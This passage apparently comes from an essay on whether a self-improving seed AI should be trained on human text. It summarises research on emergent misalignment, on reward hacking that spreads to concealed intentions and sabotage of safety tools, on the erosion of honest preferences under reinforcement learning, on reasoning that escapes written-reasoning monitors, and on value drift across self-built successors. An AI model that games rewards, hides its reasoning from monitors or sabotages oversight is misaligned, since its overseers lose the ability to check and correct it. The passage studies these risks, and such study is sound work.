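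They also produced the effect by reinforcement learning, rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers. Some of its written reasoning then referred to playing a "bad boy". Rewards carry too little information, as Turing saw, to have taught the model a whole malicious character, so it had probably already learned the character from human text. This is the strongest evidence for keeping human text out, since a blank learner would have no such character to adopt. The worrying reasoning that Zhao and colleagues noticed while training Llama with Absolute Zero might have had the same source.

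*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) adds to this evidence. It reports that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Tice and colleagues found that training a model on text about good AIs did not prevent emergent misalignment. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still misalign a model, which is a particular problem for a seed that writes its own training data.

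But the same human characters make the fault easier to find and repair. Wang and colleagues could recognise the toxic feature from the text that activated it, and in some cases the feature revealed the misalignment before their behavioural tests did. After the training on flawed code, 200 examples of good code were enough to suppress the misalignment completely, presumably because the model still had the decent assistant character it had learned earlier. If a blank learner acquired a harmful goal, its developers might have no such character to restore.

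### Do the advantages of human text last?

A seed AI would keep learning long after pretraining, so what it learned from text matters only if that learning survives. Earlier studies cited in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) found that it is harder to remove behaviour learned in pretraining through later training than the other way round, and that reinforcement learning tends to settle on the solution closest to what the model already does. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) cites a finding that reinforcement learning changes only 5 to 30 per cent of a model's parameters. Faults last for the same reason. The paper found that undesirable vocabulary in pretrained models remained after training on human feedback.

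A simple calculation shows how further training could remove this protection. Suppose pretraining has made a model try honest work 100 times as often as cheating, but honest work succeeds half the time and cheating always does. If every round of training makes each method more common in proportion to its average reward, cheating doubles relative to honest work each round and overtakes it after seven rounds (2⁷ = 128). A preference of a million to one would last 20 rounds. In practice, a model might never try such a rare cheat during training, so the cheat would never be reinforced. A blank learner with no initial preference would favour cheating after the first round.

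Real models show some of this erosion. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic experiment from November 2025 that used real coding environments from Claude's development. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools without being trained to. Wang and colleagues got a milder result from a model that had learned to exploit flawed scoring in coding tasks. It became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

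The experiments with good examples have not yet shown whether their benefits would survive this kind of pressure. Tice and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which is now a standard part of training. In August 2026, Anthropic described AI systems that had found ways to improve another model's alignment, but said it had not tested whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

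The best measurements from 2026 concern written reasoning. Many models work through a problem in words before they act, and developers often use a second model to read those words and block dangerous actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve, without writing any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. The more a model can work out silently, the less its overseers can learn from what it writes. These results don't show whether longer reinforcement learning caused the change, but they show that starting with training on human text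 does not guarantee readable reasoning.

Repeated self-modification is a harder test, and nobody seems to have measured what it does to a model's values. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept its language model fixed, so it doesn't provide that evidence. A seed that retrained its own model would risk a small change in its values each time. If each new version had a 99 per cent chance of keeping the values of the last, the chance that they survived 100 versions would be only 37 per cent. Carlsmith also points out that an AI with a strong aversion to lying might still build a successor that lies on its behalf.

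The same arithmetic applies to a blank seed. But developers could at least ask every version of a text-trained seed the same written questions, including how it would design its successor, and stop if the answers changed. They could question a blank seed this way only after it had learned a language, and by then it might have rewritten itself many times.
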